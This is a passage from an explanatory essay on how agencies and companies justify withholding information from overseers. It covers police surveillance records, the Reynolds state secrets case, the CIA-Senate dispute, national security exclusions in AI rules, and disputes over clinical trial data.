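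Agencies that expect nobody to check their claims can easily exaggerate or lie. Koningisor's clearest example is the case of Daniel Prude, who had a history of mental illness and died a week after police in Rochester, New York, pinned him to the ground with a hood over his head. Senior police officials repeatedly pressed the city to refuse a request for the body camera footage, citing an ongoing investigation. An independent inquiry later published emails showing that the department knew it had no legal basis for refusing. The pretext came to light only because the death drew national attention. Koningisor infers from police dishonesty in other settings that such pretexts are probably not rare, but nobody has measured how common they are.

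### New York's surveillance law

New York City tried to make its police explain their surveillance tools without anyone having to sue. The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the New York Police Department (NYPD) to publish a policy for each technology, describing what it can do and the rules for its use. The NYPD must publish a draft policy at least 90 days before using a new tool. The police inspector general, part of the city's Department of Investigation, must check every year whether the NYPD follows its policies.

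The inspector general could not carry out the first audit. The NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022) found that most of the 36 policies were too general to compare with what officers did. Many used identical wording about data access and retention, without naming the agencies that could see the data or saying how long the police would keep it.

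The NYPD had also covered several technologies with a single policy. It cited time constraints and operational considerations, and argued that many of the tools did the same things. The inspector general objected that this let the police add a new tool to an existing group and start using it immediately, without telling the public or the City Council. A robot called DigiDog had abilities that potentially fell under several policies, and it was unclear which applied.

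The department had largely complied with the wording of the Act, which was part of the problem. For example, the Act asked about the unequal effects of each *policy* on protected groups, not the effects of the technology itself. Secrecy affected the inspector general as well as the public. The NYPD gave the inspector general a list of its technologies, but the list did not explain what each one could do.

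The inspector general assessed compliance with the Act again in 2023 and 2024, and some of the same faults persisted. According to the NYC Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026), in October 2025 the office was still telling the NYPD to name the outside bodies with which it could share information from its gang database. The department accepted all 13 recommendations in that review. Since 2015, it has fully implemented 159 of the office's 275 recommendations on all subjects and rejected 47.

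The NYPD has also used the Glomar response. When protesters asked for records of police surveillance, it cited national security and would not say whether it had any. A judge rejected this answer in 2019, and the department then said that it had no such records. Koningisor treats the episode as an attempt to gain secrecy on weak grounds. A possible defence is that if a police force refused to confirm or deny only when it had records, every refusal would reveal that records existed. The response therefore works only if police sometimes use it when they have no records, which also makes a refusal nearly impossible for an outsider to check.

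### Courts that accepted the evasion argument, and courts that did not

Licence plate readers are a good comparison because courts have reached opposite conclusions about almost the same information. These cameras photograph every passing car, turn the plate into searchable text and record the time and place. Police use them to find stolen cars and wanted people, and can also trace where a driver has been.

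In *Matter of Lane v Port Wash. Police Dist* (2023), New York's Appellate Division, Second Department, considered whether a Long Island police force had to reveal how many licence plate readers it had and where they were. State law lets police withhold investigative techniques unless they are routine. Under a 1979 ruling, one sign that a technique is not routine is a substantial likelihood that offenders who knew about it could change their behaviour to escape detection. The Port Washington police said that disclosure would allow this, and a trial judge agreed.

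The police relied on two earlier cases where courts had upheld secrecy. In 2011 a federal judge allowed the Department of Homeland Security to withhold parts of documents about a counterterrorism programme in lower Manhattan, including the locations of cameras and plate readers. The New York Civil Liberties Union argued that the press had already described the system and that pedestrians could see many of the cameras. The judge replied that the withheld information was far more specific than anything already public. Knowing the precise locations could help criminals avoid detection, and uncertainty about them plausibly helped deter an attack.

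The other case concerned NYPD vans that use X-rays to look for explosives and drugs inside vehicles and buildings. A journalist had requested records on the vans, including test results on their radiation doses. The deputy commissioner for counterterrorism swore that revealing the vans' tactics, uses and numbers would weaken their deterrent effect and make an attack more likely. In 2016 another New York appeal court accepted this and ruled that the police could legally withhold the records. The deputy commissioner's reasons justify withholding the vans' tactics much better than they justify withholding the radiation test results.

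The *Lane* judges nevertheless ordered the Port Washington police, by three votes to one, to release the number and locations of the readers. The majority distinguished the earlier cases because those police had been fighting terrorism or using specialised technology against particular targets. Port Washington's readers recorded everybody, much as speed cameras do, and the police apparently had no rules for using them. The dissenting judge answered that criminals who knew the locations could still avoid the cameras, whatever their purpose.

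The dissenting judge had the better argument on evasion alone, because a camera that photographs everyone is no harder to drive around than one aimed at suspects. The majority's points are more relevant to the fourth step of the anti-circumvention argument, which compares the harm of disclosure with its benefits. People have more reason to want to know about a system that records everyone under no published rules. Even the majority thought the police had a reasonable basis for refusing that request, so it did not award legal fees for it. It ordered the trial court to inspect the records privately before deciding on a separate request, for five years of alerts shared with other forces.

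A Massachusetts judge went further in September 2026. The ACLU of Massachusetts had been seeking records of the State Police's license plate readers for more than five years. It wanted the camera locations and the audit logs showing which officers searched the database, when and why. The State Police did not answer its 2023 request until the ACLU sued, then withheld both sets of records under exemptions for public safety and investigations.

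A State Police lieutenant said in a sworn statement that criminals carrying weapons or explosives could change their routes to avoid plate-reading cameras. In the Massachusetts Superior Court's *Memorandum of Decision and Order on Parties' Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Keren Goldenberg called this "possible, but speculative". The public safety exemption covers records whose release is *likely* to endanger the public, and she found no evidence that releasing these records was likely to do so. The cameras stood outdoors in public view, a crowd-sourced website claimed to map 1,172 plate readers in the state, and the state's highest court had mentioned cameras at two bridges. She found that the police's fear of vandalism did not meet the standard either.

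Her reasoning is less convincing for hidden cameras, which she did not discuss separately. The State Police class some of their readers as covert, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for Summary Judgment*. A complete official list would also be more useful to a smuggler than a volunteer map, as the federal judge reasoned in the Manhattan case. The ACLU answered that covert cameras also stand in public places, where AI or other tools could find them in street photographs. The police had cited advances in AI and image analysis as a reason to keep more records secret.

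The ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) also argued that the State Police had never exercised judgment about these records and were inventing reasons after the fact for a blanket policy of withholding. Judge Goldenberg did not need to decide the police's motives, because their reasons failed on the merits.

The claim about the audit logs was weaker still. The State Police said a criminal could learn from the logs whether officers were looking for him, but the ACLU had excluded plate numbers and other identifying details from its request, so he could not have learned this from them. The logs can reveal misuse of the system. Logs that other Massachusetts police departments had released showed that a Texas officer had searched a national plate database, which included Massachusetts records, for a woman who had managed her own abortion. Judge Goldenberg accepted that police might need to withhold individual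 entries temporarily to protect an open investigation, but the State Police had not claimed that any of the withheld entries concerned one.

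## Intelligence: asking courts and legislators to defer to the agency

The Massachusetts judge who ordered the release of the licence plate camera records called a police lieutenant's fears speculative. Judges rarely say this about the fears of an intelligence agency's head. They are familiar with roadside cameras, but most have never run a spy or planned an air raid, and they know that a mistake could get people killed.

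Deference usually develops when an agency asserts that disclosure would harm national security and the overseer, feeling unqualified to doubt it, accepts the assertion instead of inspecting the material. Her incentives also favor secrecy. If she releases a document and an agent dies, everyone will know she made the decision, but if she wrongly keeps a document secret, probably nobody will find out.

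Agencies usually know more about their enemies than judges do. A judge needs that knowledge to estimate how much harm disclosing a secret would cause, but not to see whether a document contains the secret. Fisher (2007), in *The State Secrets Privilege*, describes a 1949 case about a plane crash on Long Island that killed a private citizen. The judge read the Navy's report on the crash, found no military secrets and ordered the Navy to give it to the plaintiff. Four years later, the Supreme Court let the government refuse to show a judge a very similar report.

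### The B-29 crash and the widows' lawsuit

On 6 October 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber was testing secret electronic equipment when an engine caught fire. The plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government under a law that makes it liable for negligence much as a private person would be. They asked for the official accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

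The government first argued that regulations made accident reports confidential and that the documents were hearsay. It raised military secrets only after Judge William Kirkpatrick ruled against it in 1950. The Secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, then filed a claim that the plane had been on a confidential mission with confidential equipment. The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that releasing the documents would seriously hamper national security. He also offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything unclassified.

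Kirkpatrick then ordered the government to show him the documents so he could decide whether they contained secrets. The government had already argued that this decision belonged to the executive, not the courts, and it refused. Kirkpatrick therefore treated negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeal court agreed with him and warned that granting the government the power it wanted would be a small step from letting it withhold records because they might embarrass officials.

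In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It upheld the *state secrets privilege*, which is the government's power to keep evidence out of court on national security grounds, and set out rules for using it:

- The head of the department must claim the privilege formally, after considering the matter personally.
- The judge must decide whether the circumstances justify the claim, without forcing the government to disclose what the privilege protects.
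- The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe.
- Once the judge is satisfied that there is a "reasonable danger" of exposing military secrets, she should not insist on seeing the evidence, even alone in her chambers.
- If military secrets really are at stake, even the most compelling need for the evidence cannot override the privilege.

The Court insisted that judges could not abandon control of the evidence to "the caprice of executive officers". But it found a reasonable danger that the report would expose military secrets without looking at it, because the plane had been testing secret equipment and the report might well refer to it. The justices also thought the widows had little need for the report, since they could have questioned the crew.

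The Court based its approach on the right against self-incrimination. A witness who had to prove that his answer would incriminate him would lose the protection he was claiming. The comparison is weak, because a witness who confesses to a judge has confessed to the state that may prosecute him, whereas a judge can read an accident report without revealing it to the Soviet Union.

The privilege now reaches well beyond accident reports. After 2001 the government used it against lawsuits over secret eavesdropping and the treatment of terrorism suspects. In 2006 a federal court dismissed a suit by Khaled El-Masri, who said the CIA had illegally detained him and that he had been tortured.

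### What the accident report contained

The widows settled for $170,000, about three quarters of the original award. According to the ABA Journal's *March 9, 1953* (2015), the Air Force declassified the report in 1996. Judith Loether, who was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash, found it online in 2000. She expected it to contain military secrets, but it mentioned the secret equipment without describing it.

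The report did describe Air Force failures. As Fisher recounts, the Air Force had not installed heat shields on the plane, and nobody had briefed the civilian engineers on parachutes or emergency escape. The report also contradicted one of the government's answers in the lawsuit. The widows' lawyers had asked whether the government had prescribed any changes to B-29 engines to prevent overheating and reduce the fire risk, and it had answered no.

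Later accounts of the declassified records blamed the Air Force for the crash. *Original 'state secrets' case papers not 'fraud on court'* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2005) attributed it to negligence by the base commander, mechanics and crew, and the ABA Journal attributed the engine fire to poor maintenance.

Loether and other relatives asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case. Their petition, which the Federation of American Scientists (2003) quoted, described a fraud that had "cheated three struggling widows". The Court refused, so they started again in the lower courts.

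In its March 2006 brief in *Herring v. United States*, the Justice Department argued in the government's defence that Finletter had claimed secrecy for the aircraft itself as well as the equipment, and that an enemy could have used details of the B-29's faults. This was a serious concern in August 1950, when B-29s were bombing North Korea. The report also named the squadron running the project and revealed that the work needed planes that could drop bombs and fly at or above 20,000 feet. The Air Force had feared that such facts could expose Banshee, a project to build a pilotless guided missile.

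The relatives suspected that officials had lied to create a test case for a new privilege. The Justice Department replied that in 1952 the government had mainly argued for a much broader power to withhold documents and spent only a few pages on military secrets. It also pointed out that the widows' lawyers had apparently questioned the surviving crew after the Supreme Court's ruling and then chosen to settle.

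The Third Circuit had already unanimously rejected the relatives' case in *Herring v. United States* (2005). To prove fraud on the court, the relatives had to show that an officer of the court had intentionally deceived it. Because they accused officials of lying under oath, they also had to show that the officials' statements had no reasonable truthful reading. Finletter had objected to disclosing the plane's "mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The judges concluded that this wording could cover the workings of the B-29, and noted that the widows' lawyers had read it that way in the original case. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2006.

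This ruling does not establish that the secrecy claim was sound, because the judges asked only whether Finletter's words could be true and did not consider whether releasing the report would have done harm. They also dismissed the suit before the relatives could obtain evidence about what the officials had intended.

The report also does not prove that the Air Force invented the claim to hide its negligence. The false answer and the late appearance of the secrecy claim are suspicious, but if the Air Force was trying to conceal the cause of the crash, it would have taken a risk by letting the survivors testify. It also had a more respectable motive. It argued at length in 1952 that airmen may speak more openly to accident investigators if their statements stay private. If that was the real reason, the claim about military secrets was a pretext but not a cover-up.

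The claim was at least exaggerated. The government could have redacted the few lines about the mission and let the lawyers read the rest under a protective order. It could certainly have shown the report to Kirkpatrick. The Supreme Court could not detect the exaggeration under its own rule, because it relied on the secret mission, the formal claim and the sworn statement. All three would have been the same whether the report described the equipment in detail or did not mention it.

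### The mosaic argument

In a footnote, the Third Circuit added that even if Finletter had meant only the mission and its equipment, the government would deserve some deference, because judges could hardly tell which seemingly insignificant facts would have interested "a Soviet spy fifty years ago". This is the *mosaic argument*, that pieces of information harmless on their own can be harmful when combined.

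Suppose a spy knows that an air force is testing a missile at one of 1,000 airfields. One document gives the runway's length, another the local weather on the day of a test, and a third the type of fuel delivered. If each fact rules out nine tenths of the airfields still on his list, the three leave only one. A judge who read any one of these documents would see little harm in releasing it. Foreign intelligence services employ people to combine facts this way, and the agency may be the only party in court that knows which other facts have already leaked.

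The argument is hard to refute because the danger of releasing a document depends mostly on information outside it. To show that a fact is harmless, a challenger would need to know what the enemy has already collected and what it is looking for, which even the agency may not know. Almost any fact could be useful to the enemy when combined with others. An agency could use the argument to withhold its canteen's food orders, and it might be right, since the orders would suggest how many people work there.

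But the mosaic argument is about what an enemy might collect, so it is a stronger reason to keep information from the public than from a judge. A judge could ask the agency to explain in private which other facts an enemy might combine with the document, and what the combination would reveal. If the agency can't describe any such combination, it has shown only that harm is conceivable.

### Refusing to confirm or deny

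The Glomar response that police have used takes its name from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist requested records about the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

Such refusals can be necessary. Suppose someone asks the CIA whether it has employed each of 100 foreign officials as a spy. If it answers "no" for 97 and refuses to comment on the other three, it has probably identified its spies. It can protect them only by refusing to answer for all 100. The Justice Department used similar reasoning in 2006, in a lawsuit over AT&T's alleged help with government eavesdropping. Its lawyer told the court that claiming the privilege did not indicate whether the allegations were true, as Fisher notes.

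After an ordinary refusal, a challenger knows that a document exists and can ask how long it is or whether the agency could release part of it. The challenger cannot get answers to these questions if the agency will not confirm that the document exists.

The argument is weaker when the secret is already widely known, but it can still succeed. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court considered whether the government could refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a secret prison in Poland. Journalists had reported on the prison for years, and the European Court of Human Rights had found that the CIA held the detainee Abu Zubaydah there. The Supreme Court still accepted the CIA's argument that official confirmation would damage the trust of foreign intelligence services, which cooperate with the CIA on the understanding that it will keep their secrets. This harm is real, but outsiders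 have almost no way to measure it.

### The Senate committee and the CIA

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence oversees spy agencies, and its staff have security clearances. An agency therefore has less reason to call the senators and their staff unqualified, or to fear that they will publish what they read. In 2009 the committee began investigating the CIA's post-9/11 secret detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects, after learning that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations.

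The CIA gave the committee's staff more than six million pages, but contractors screened the documents first, and the CIA required staff to read them on computers at its facility in Virginia. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, told the Senate in March 2014 that the CIA had removed more than 900 documents or pages in 2010 after supplying them. She said CIA staff first denied this, then blamed the contractors, and then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied.

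The worst dispute concerned the Panetta Review, a set of internal CIA drafts summarising the same records and named after former director Leon Panetta. Feinstein said her staff had found the drafts with a search tool the CIA provided, and that the drafts supported some of the committee's criticisms, which the CIA later disputed in its official response. Her staff took a partial copy to a safe in the Senate because they feared that the CIA would remove or destroy the drafts.

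The CIA, however, considered the drafts privileged internal discussions that it had never agreed to share, and suspected that the staff had exploited a weakness in its network. It searched the committee's side of the network to find out. One of its lawyers then reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. Feinstein noted that the committee's study mentioned this lawyer by name more than 1,600 times.

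In July 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and that the criminal referral was based on inaccurate information. The director, John Brennan, apologised to Feinstein. But a review board he appointed recommended against punishing them, because the two sides had never clearly agreed what the CIA could do if it suspected a security breach. The Justice Department did not prosecute anyone.

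The committee published a summary of its study in December 2014, but the full report of more than 6,000 pages remained classified. The committee concluded that the CIA's harsh interrogation methods had been ineffective and that the agency had misled the White House and Congress about them. The CIA admitted serious mistakes but denied systematically misleading the White House or Congress, and said the detainees had provided valuable intelligence. Republican members of the committee criticised the study, partly because staff had not interviewed the officials involved.

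The danger of publication cannot explain why the CIA wanted to keep the drafts from people who were already reading its secret cables. Its better argument was that officials write less candidly if they expect overseers to read their drafts. That concern is reasonable, but these drafts mattered because they could show whether the CIA's staff agreed with its official response. The dispute also shows a weakness in supervised reading rooms, such as the one the AI company in the invented case could offer its auditor. If the organisation under investigation controls the computers, it may be able to remove documents and see what its overseer has found.

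### National security exclusions for AI

In each of these disputes, an agency had to justify withholding something from an overseer. The European Union's AI Act largely spares security agencies from having to do so. The Act sets rules for developing and using AI, including documentation requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. But its *Article 2* exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a government or a private company supplies them.

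*Recital 24*, in the explanatory preamble to the EU AI Act, bases the military exemption partly on the EU treaty, which leaves national security to member states, and partly on the special nature of defence policy. Both reasons concern who should supervise the systems rather than whether supervision would be dangerous. A country can still impose strict rules of its own, but if it doesn't, its agencies may escape the Act's requirements without having to show that complying would harm anyone.

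This exclusion remains in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, changed other parts of Article 2 but not the exclusion.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion considerably. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou notes in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that a system used for both national security and ordinary policing must still comply with the Act. Few agencies can build AI without commercial suppliers, who may not find it profitable to build a separate version for them. She also argues that the exclusion conflicts with a 2020 ruling by the EU's highest court, which confined an earlier national security exemption to activities that involve no private companies.

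But EU countries have no common definition of national security, and critics fear that governments will stretch the term to cover areas such as border control. A regulator who doubts that a system qualifies faces a version of Kirkpatrick's problem. She may need to inspect the system to find out whether it is outside her authority, and the agency can reply that she has no authority to inspect it.

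In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* replaced the United States' rules on AI in national security, rescinding a 2024 memorandum issued under President Biden and its associated guidance. A framework published with the earlier memorandum had prohibited certain uses of AI and set out concrete steps for protecting people's rights, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. EPIC complains that the new memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect those rights.

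The new memorandum still requires agencies to test their AI systems and follow the law, and forbids them to use AI for unlawful surveillance or censorship. But it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, creates no independent body to check them, and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The memorandum called for a more detailed policy on the use of AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both by 3 September 2026. Some of the annex's contents may well need to be secret, but the public will not be able to tell whether it weakens the published rules.

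The White House also wants to prevent suppliers from disabling or materially changing an AI system that soldiers or intelligence officers rely on, unless the government approves. The military has an obvious reason for this, since a system that stops working during a battle could get people killed. But a company that discovers an agency misusing its model may then be unable to stop the misuse.

AI also weakens the usual case for deferring to agencies. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the government depends on technology it did not design and cannot replicate. The supplier may know more than the agency about how a model behaves, even if the agency knows best what an enemy could do with a secret.

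The congressional intelligence committees can still question agencies about their use of AI, but some other overseers have lost members or leaders. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving it with one member when it needs three to make formal decisions. He also dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general that month, including the one responsible for the Defense Department. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but did not reinstate the inspectors general who had sued.

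## Pharmaceuticals: withholding trial data to protect patients and public confidence

Drug companies cannot sell a medicine until a regulator has examined the evidence, so a company that wants to keep trial data secret has usually shown at least some of it to a government already. Disputes are therefore mostly about whether companies may withhold data from the public and whether independent researchers may check the regulator's work. Since 2010, researchers have obtained many of the disputed documents and can now compare the companies' warnings with what the documents contained.

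### What a journal article leaves out

A *clinical study report* is a company's detailed account of a trial, written for regulators. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, explain that it has the same basic sections as a journal article but runs to hundreds or thousands of pages. It also includes the protocol (the plan for running the trial), the analysis plan, and long tables and listings. In the trials compared in *Benefits and harms of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines*, the study reports had on average 121 times as many pages as the journal articles.

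The shorter journal articles often leave out important results. Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues (2013), in *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes*, obtained full study reports for 101 trials while assessing medicines for Germany's health system. They looked for 1,080 results that matter to patients, such as deaths, symptoms and side effects. The study reports gave complete information on 86% of these results, and the journal articles on 23%. Adding public trial registries to the articles raised their figure to 39%. For deaths, the study reports were complete every time and the articles 30% of the time.

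Part of the gap exists because 36 of the trials had no journal article. The researchers generally could not compel companies to share trial reports, so the sample also leaves out any trial whose report the company refused to provide.

Missing results do not always change the conclusion, so a company that withholds a study report may have nothing damaging to hide. For the HPV vaccines, researchers found no data in articles and registries on a quarter of the outcomes they had planned to study, but adding the study reports did not reverse any of the findings they could compare.

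### Two protective arguments and a commercial one

Companies have offered two reasons for secrecy that concern the public's welfare, one of which is privacy. Study reports describe patients' medical histories and individual side effects, so a neighbour might recognise a 71-year-old diabetic who died a week after eye surgery, even without a name. If patients fear being identified, fewer may volunteer for trials, which would harm people who need new medicines.

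The other is public alarm. Someone with thousands of pages of data can search them for a frightening result. An analyst who tests a harmless drug for 100 unrelated side effects, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, should expect about five false alarms. If newspapers report one of them, patients may stop taking a medicine they need.

Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold trial data, since rivals could use it to develop or license competing products. This worry can be justified. Arnold & Porter's *Interim Relief Granted in Challenge to EMA's Decision* (2013) reports that when the drug company InterMune sued to stop the release of its data in 2013, a competitor had requested the data. But secrecy for commercial reasons protects the company, and helps patients only indirectly, by making medicines more profitable to develop.

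Doshi and colleagues propose a different remedy for each protective argument. Companies can redact personal details. Researchers can publish their analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to search for an alarming result and then present it as the one they had planned to look for.

### Tamiflu

Before the 2009 flu pandemic, the United States had spent nearly $1.5 billion stockpiling Tamiflu, an antiviral drug made by Roche. Health agencies in the US, Europe and Australia said the drug would reduce complications. Doshi and colleagues traced most of these claims to a single 2003 analysis of ten trials, all run by Roche. *Reporting bias in medical research* notes that only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

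The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew about the same trials, concluded that they did not show fewer complications, and made Roche say so on the label. This did not stop other agencies, including American ones, from relying on the 2003 analysis to claim that the drug reduced complications.

In 2009 researchers from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, asked Roche for the data. Roche refused, and Doshi and colleagues, who were among those researchers, later published its reasons.

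| Date | Roche's reason | The reviewers' reply |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Another group was starting a similar analysis | Roche could share the data with both |
| December 2009 | The reviewers would not sign a confidentiality agreement | It would have made them keep the data, and the agreement itself, secret |
| August 2010 | Patient confidentiality and intellectual property limited what Roche could release | Roche could anonymise personal data, and these concerns did not seem to apply to trial protocols |
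| August 2010 | Some reviewers lacked independence | Roche never gave the details it had promised |
| January 2011 | The reviewers had all the data they required | Roche had not supplied the trial protocols or a full record of changes to them |
| April 2011 | Reviewing detailed data was the job of regulators | Independent researchers also weigh benefits and risks, and need the details to do so |
| January 2012 | Roche had made the full data available to regulators | The European regulator lacked full reports for at least 15 trials, apparently because it had not asked for them |

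This is one side's account, and some of Roche's requests were fair. For example, the company asked to see the reviewers' analysis plan, which would have helped prevent cherry-picking. The reviewers agreed that this was reasonable and sent the plan in December 2010. A month later Roche refused again for other reasons. A large company can have several sincere worries at once, but if it raises a new objection each time one is met, the objections are probably not its real reason for refusing.

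In December 2009 Roche publicly promised full study reports "within the coming days", but the roughly 3,200 pages it supplied were only part of the reports for the ten trials. In 2011 the European regulator released tens of thousands more pages under its access rules, with minimal redactions, and the reviewers found no commercially sensitive information in them. Torjesen (2014), in *Cochrane review questions effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors*, writes that it took four and a half years to get complete data from Roche and from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which makes the similar drug Relenza. Oxford University's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) records that 107 full study reports became public on 9 April 2014.

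Cochrane's conclusions had changed considerably by then. Its 2006 review had relied on the ten-trial analysis for evidence on complications, which the reviewers warned in 2009 "may be unreliable". The 2014 review used the internal reports of 20 Tamiflu trials and 26 Relenza trials, with more than 24,000 participants in total. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours (margin of error 8.4 to 25.1 hours), according to I.M. Matters' *Review of anti-flu drugs find little benefit, side effects* (2014). The reviewers did not find that it kept people out of hospital or prevented serious complications. It caused more nausea and vomiting, and people who took it to prevent flu had more headaches, psychiatric disturbances and kidney problems. The review concluded that England's health department had wasted more than £500 million on stockpiling the two drugs.

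The full data did not end the argument, but both sides could now argue about the same trials. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later Roche-funded analysis, which also found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by about a day. It found this benefit only in patients with laboratory-confirmed flu, so including people with other illnesses makes the drug look weaker. The Cochrane reviewers had themselves said they were unsure whether their conclusions about seasonal flu applied to a pandemic, which is what the stockpiles were for.

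### Study 329

The Tamiflu reviewers needed results that the articles had left out. The published article on Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents, misrepresented the results.

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, sponsored a trial of paroxetine, sold as Paxil. A 2001 article about the trial implied that the drug was safe and effective for depressed children. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* recounts that a ghostwriter at a medical communications company produced every draft from a summary of the final study report. SmithKline Beecham then sent the article to doctors who were prescribing the drug to adolescents, a use regulators had not approved. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data.

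The 2015 reanalysis went back to the case report forms, on which trial staff record what happens to each participant. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that the researchers found the original team had miscategorized some side effects. For example, the team had recorded some events as "mood lability" that the researchers judged to be suicidality. They concluded that the trial had not shown the drug to be safe or effective.

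No one could have found this error from a table of side effects, because the table would have listed the cases as mood lability. The researchers had to read records of individual teenagers in distress, the kind of records that most need privacy. They had forms for only 34% of the participants, so they could not check for similar mistakes in the rest.

The original data remain in circulation despite corrections to the record. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had to examine how older trials with serious data problems affected their estimates.

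### The European fight over disclosure

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, decided in 2010 to release study reports on request. By April 2013 it had released over 1.9 million pages, according to EMA's *European Medicines Agency receives interim decisions of the General Court* (2013). The companies InterMune and AbbVie then brought the first legal challenges to the policy, and a judge temporarily blocked the releases they contested.

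A memo leaked in July 2013 from EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, described a campaign run jointly with its American counterpart in response to EMA's plans to publish trial data. eyeforpharma's *The Devil is in the Detail* printed the text. The campaign assigned the protective argument to patients and the commercial argument to businesses. Its first item was to mobilise patient groups "to express concern about the risk to public health" from unscientific reuse of data, and its third was to work with other industries worried about trade secrets.

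This doesn't prove that the protective argument was insincere. EFPIA's director, Richard Bergström, said that "mobilising" was ordinary office language and that the association was seeking support for a plan, announced that week, to share data with researchers. The Guardian's reporter replied that he had asked which groups the industry was mobilising and why, and had received only a general statement. The European Patients' Forum, which represents some of the patients whom secrecy was supposed to protect, denied in *Clarifications of editorial content to the article* (2013) that the industry was mobilising patient groups, and said that the forum and its members had consistently called for the publication of all trial results.

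AbbVie's case concerned three study reports on Humira, an anti-inflammatory drug later reported to be the world's best seller. The company first argued that the reports were entirely confidential. In November 2013 a higher court overturned the temporary ban on releasing them, because AbbVie had not shown that disclosure was likely to cause serious and irreparable damage. AbbVie dropped the case in April 2014 after EMA agreed to redact parts of the reports. Murray (2014), in *Abbvie withdraw case against European Medicines Agency*, pointed out that outsiders might never know whether this was good news unless somebody saw the redacted parts.

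The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, could see the redacted passages because she had the power to demand the full reports from EMA. She sent the agency 75 questions. By the time of her *Decision on own-initiative inquiry OI/3/2014/FOR* in June 2016, EMA had released most of the disputed text to a later applicant. O'Reilly accepted the redactions that protected personal data but was not persuaded by several made on commercial grounds. EMA had withheld the batch numbers of the medicine used in the trials, although similar numbers appear on every box sold. In another case, the published text reported no clinically important differences between groups of patients, but figures in a partly redacted table suggested some.

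The main justification for the redactions had been that the information was relevant to products still in development. O'Reilly agreed that such information could be sensitive. But the reports dated from 2007 at the latest, and she objected that EMA should not simply take a company's word for it. She also suggested that companies state in advance which event would end the need for each redaction, such as the publication of the research in a journal.

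In 2020 the EU's highest court adopted a similar standard in *PTC Therapeutics v EMA*. PTC had argued that EMA must presume a whole study report to be confidential. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), the judges ruled that EMA may presume this but does not have to. Before EMA decides, a company that objects to disclosure must identify the passages concerned and explain how releasing them would harm its interests. An unsupported claim that someone might misuse the data is not enough. The ruling helps researchers when EMA wants to release reports, but it would help them less against an agency that preferred secrecy.

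EMA also publishes reports without waiting for a request, under Policy 0070. Companies must propose and justify any commercial redactions. The first reports appeared in October 2016, but EMA (2023) explains that it suspended the policy in December 2018 as part of its business continuity plans. It made an exception for Covid-19 products from 2020, and restarted the policy in September 2023 for medicines with new active substances. Publication therefore stopped for almost five years for most new medicines, without anyone having to argue that publishing the reports was harmful.

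*Revised Scope and updated Toolkit* (Quigley, 2024) set out EMA's plan to widen the policy to all new applications, including those that companies withdraw or the agency rejects, and to major extensions of existing approvals. The policy still excludes generic medicines and biosimilars (close copies of existing biological drugs). Kirkegaard (2025) writes that the wider scope has applied since April 2025.

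### Could anyone identify the patients?

In *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (2020), Branson, Good and colleagues tested the privacy argument by commissioning an attempt to re-identify trial participants. One team anonymised a report on an eye drop for diabetics recovering from cataract surgery. The team removed or blurred details until the estimated chance of correctly identifying a participant was no more than 0.09, the limit set by the EMA and Canada's regulator. This is roughly the chance of picking the right person from eleven who fit the description.

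A separate team then tried to name the 500 American participants, using sources such as social media and death records. After 145 hours it had six possible matches and low confidence in all of them. In earlier studies of this kind, about 23% of suspected matches were correct. At that rate, the team would have identified one or two of the 500 people. Four of the six possible matches came from death records, and only five participants in the trial had died, so a patient with an unusual outcome may be much easier to find than the average suggests.

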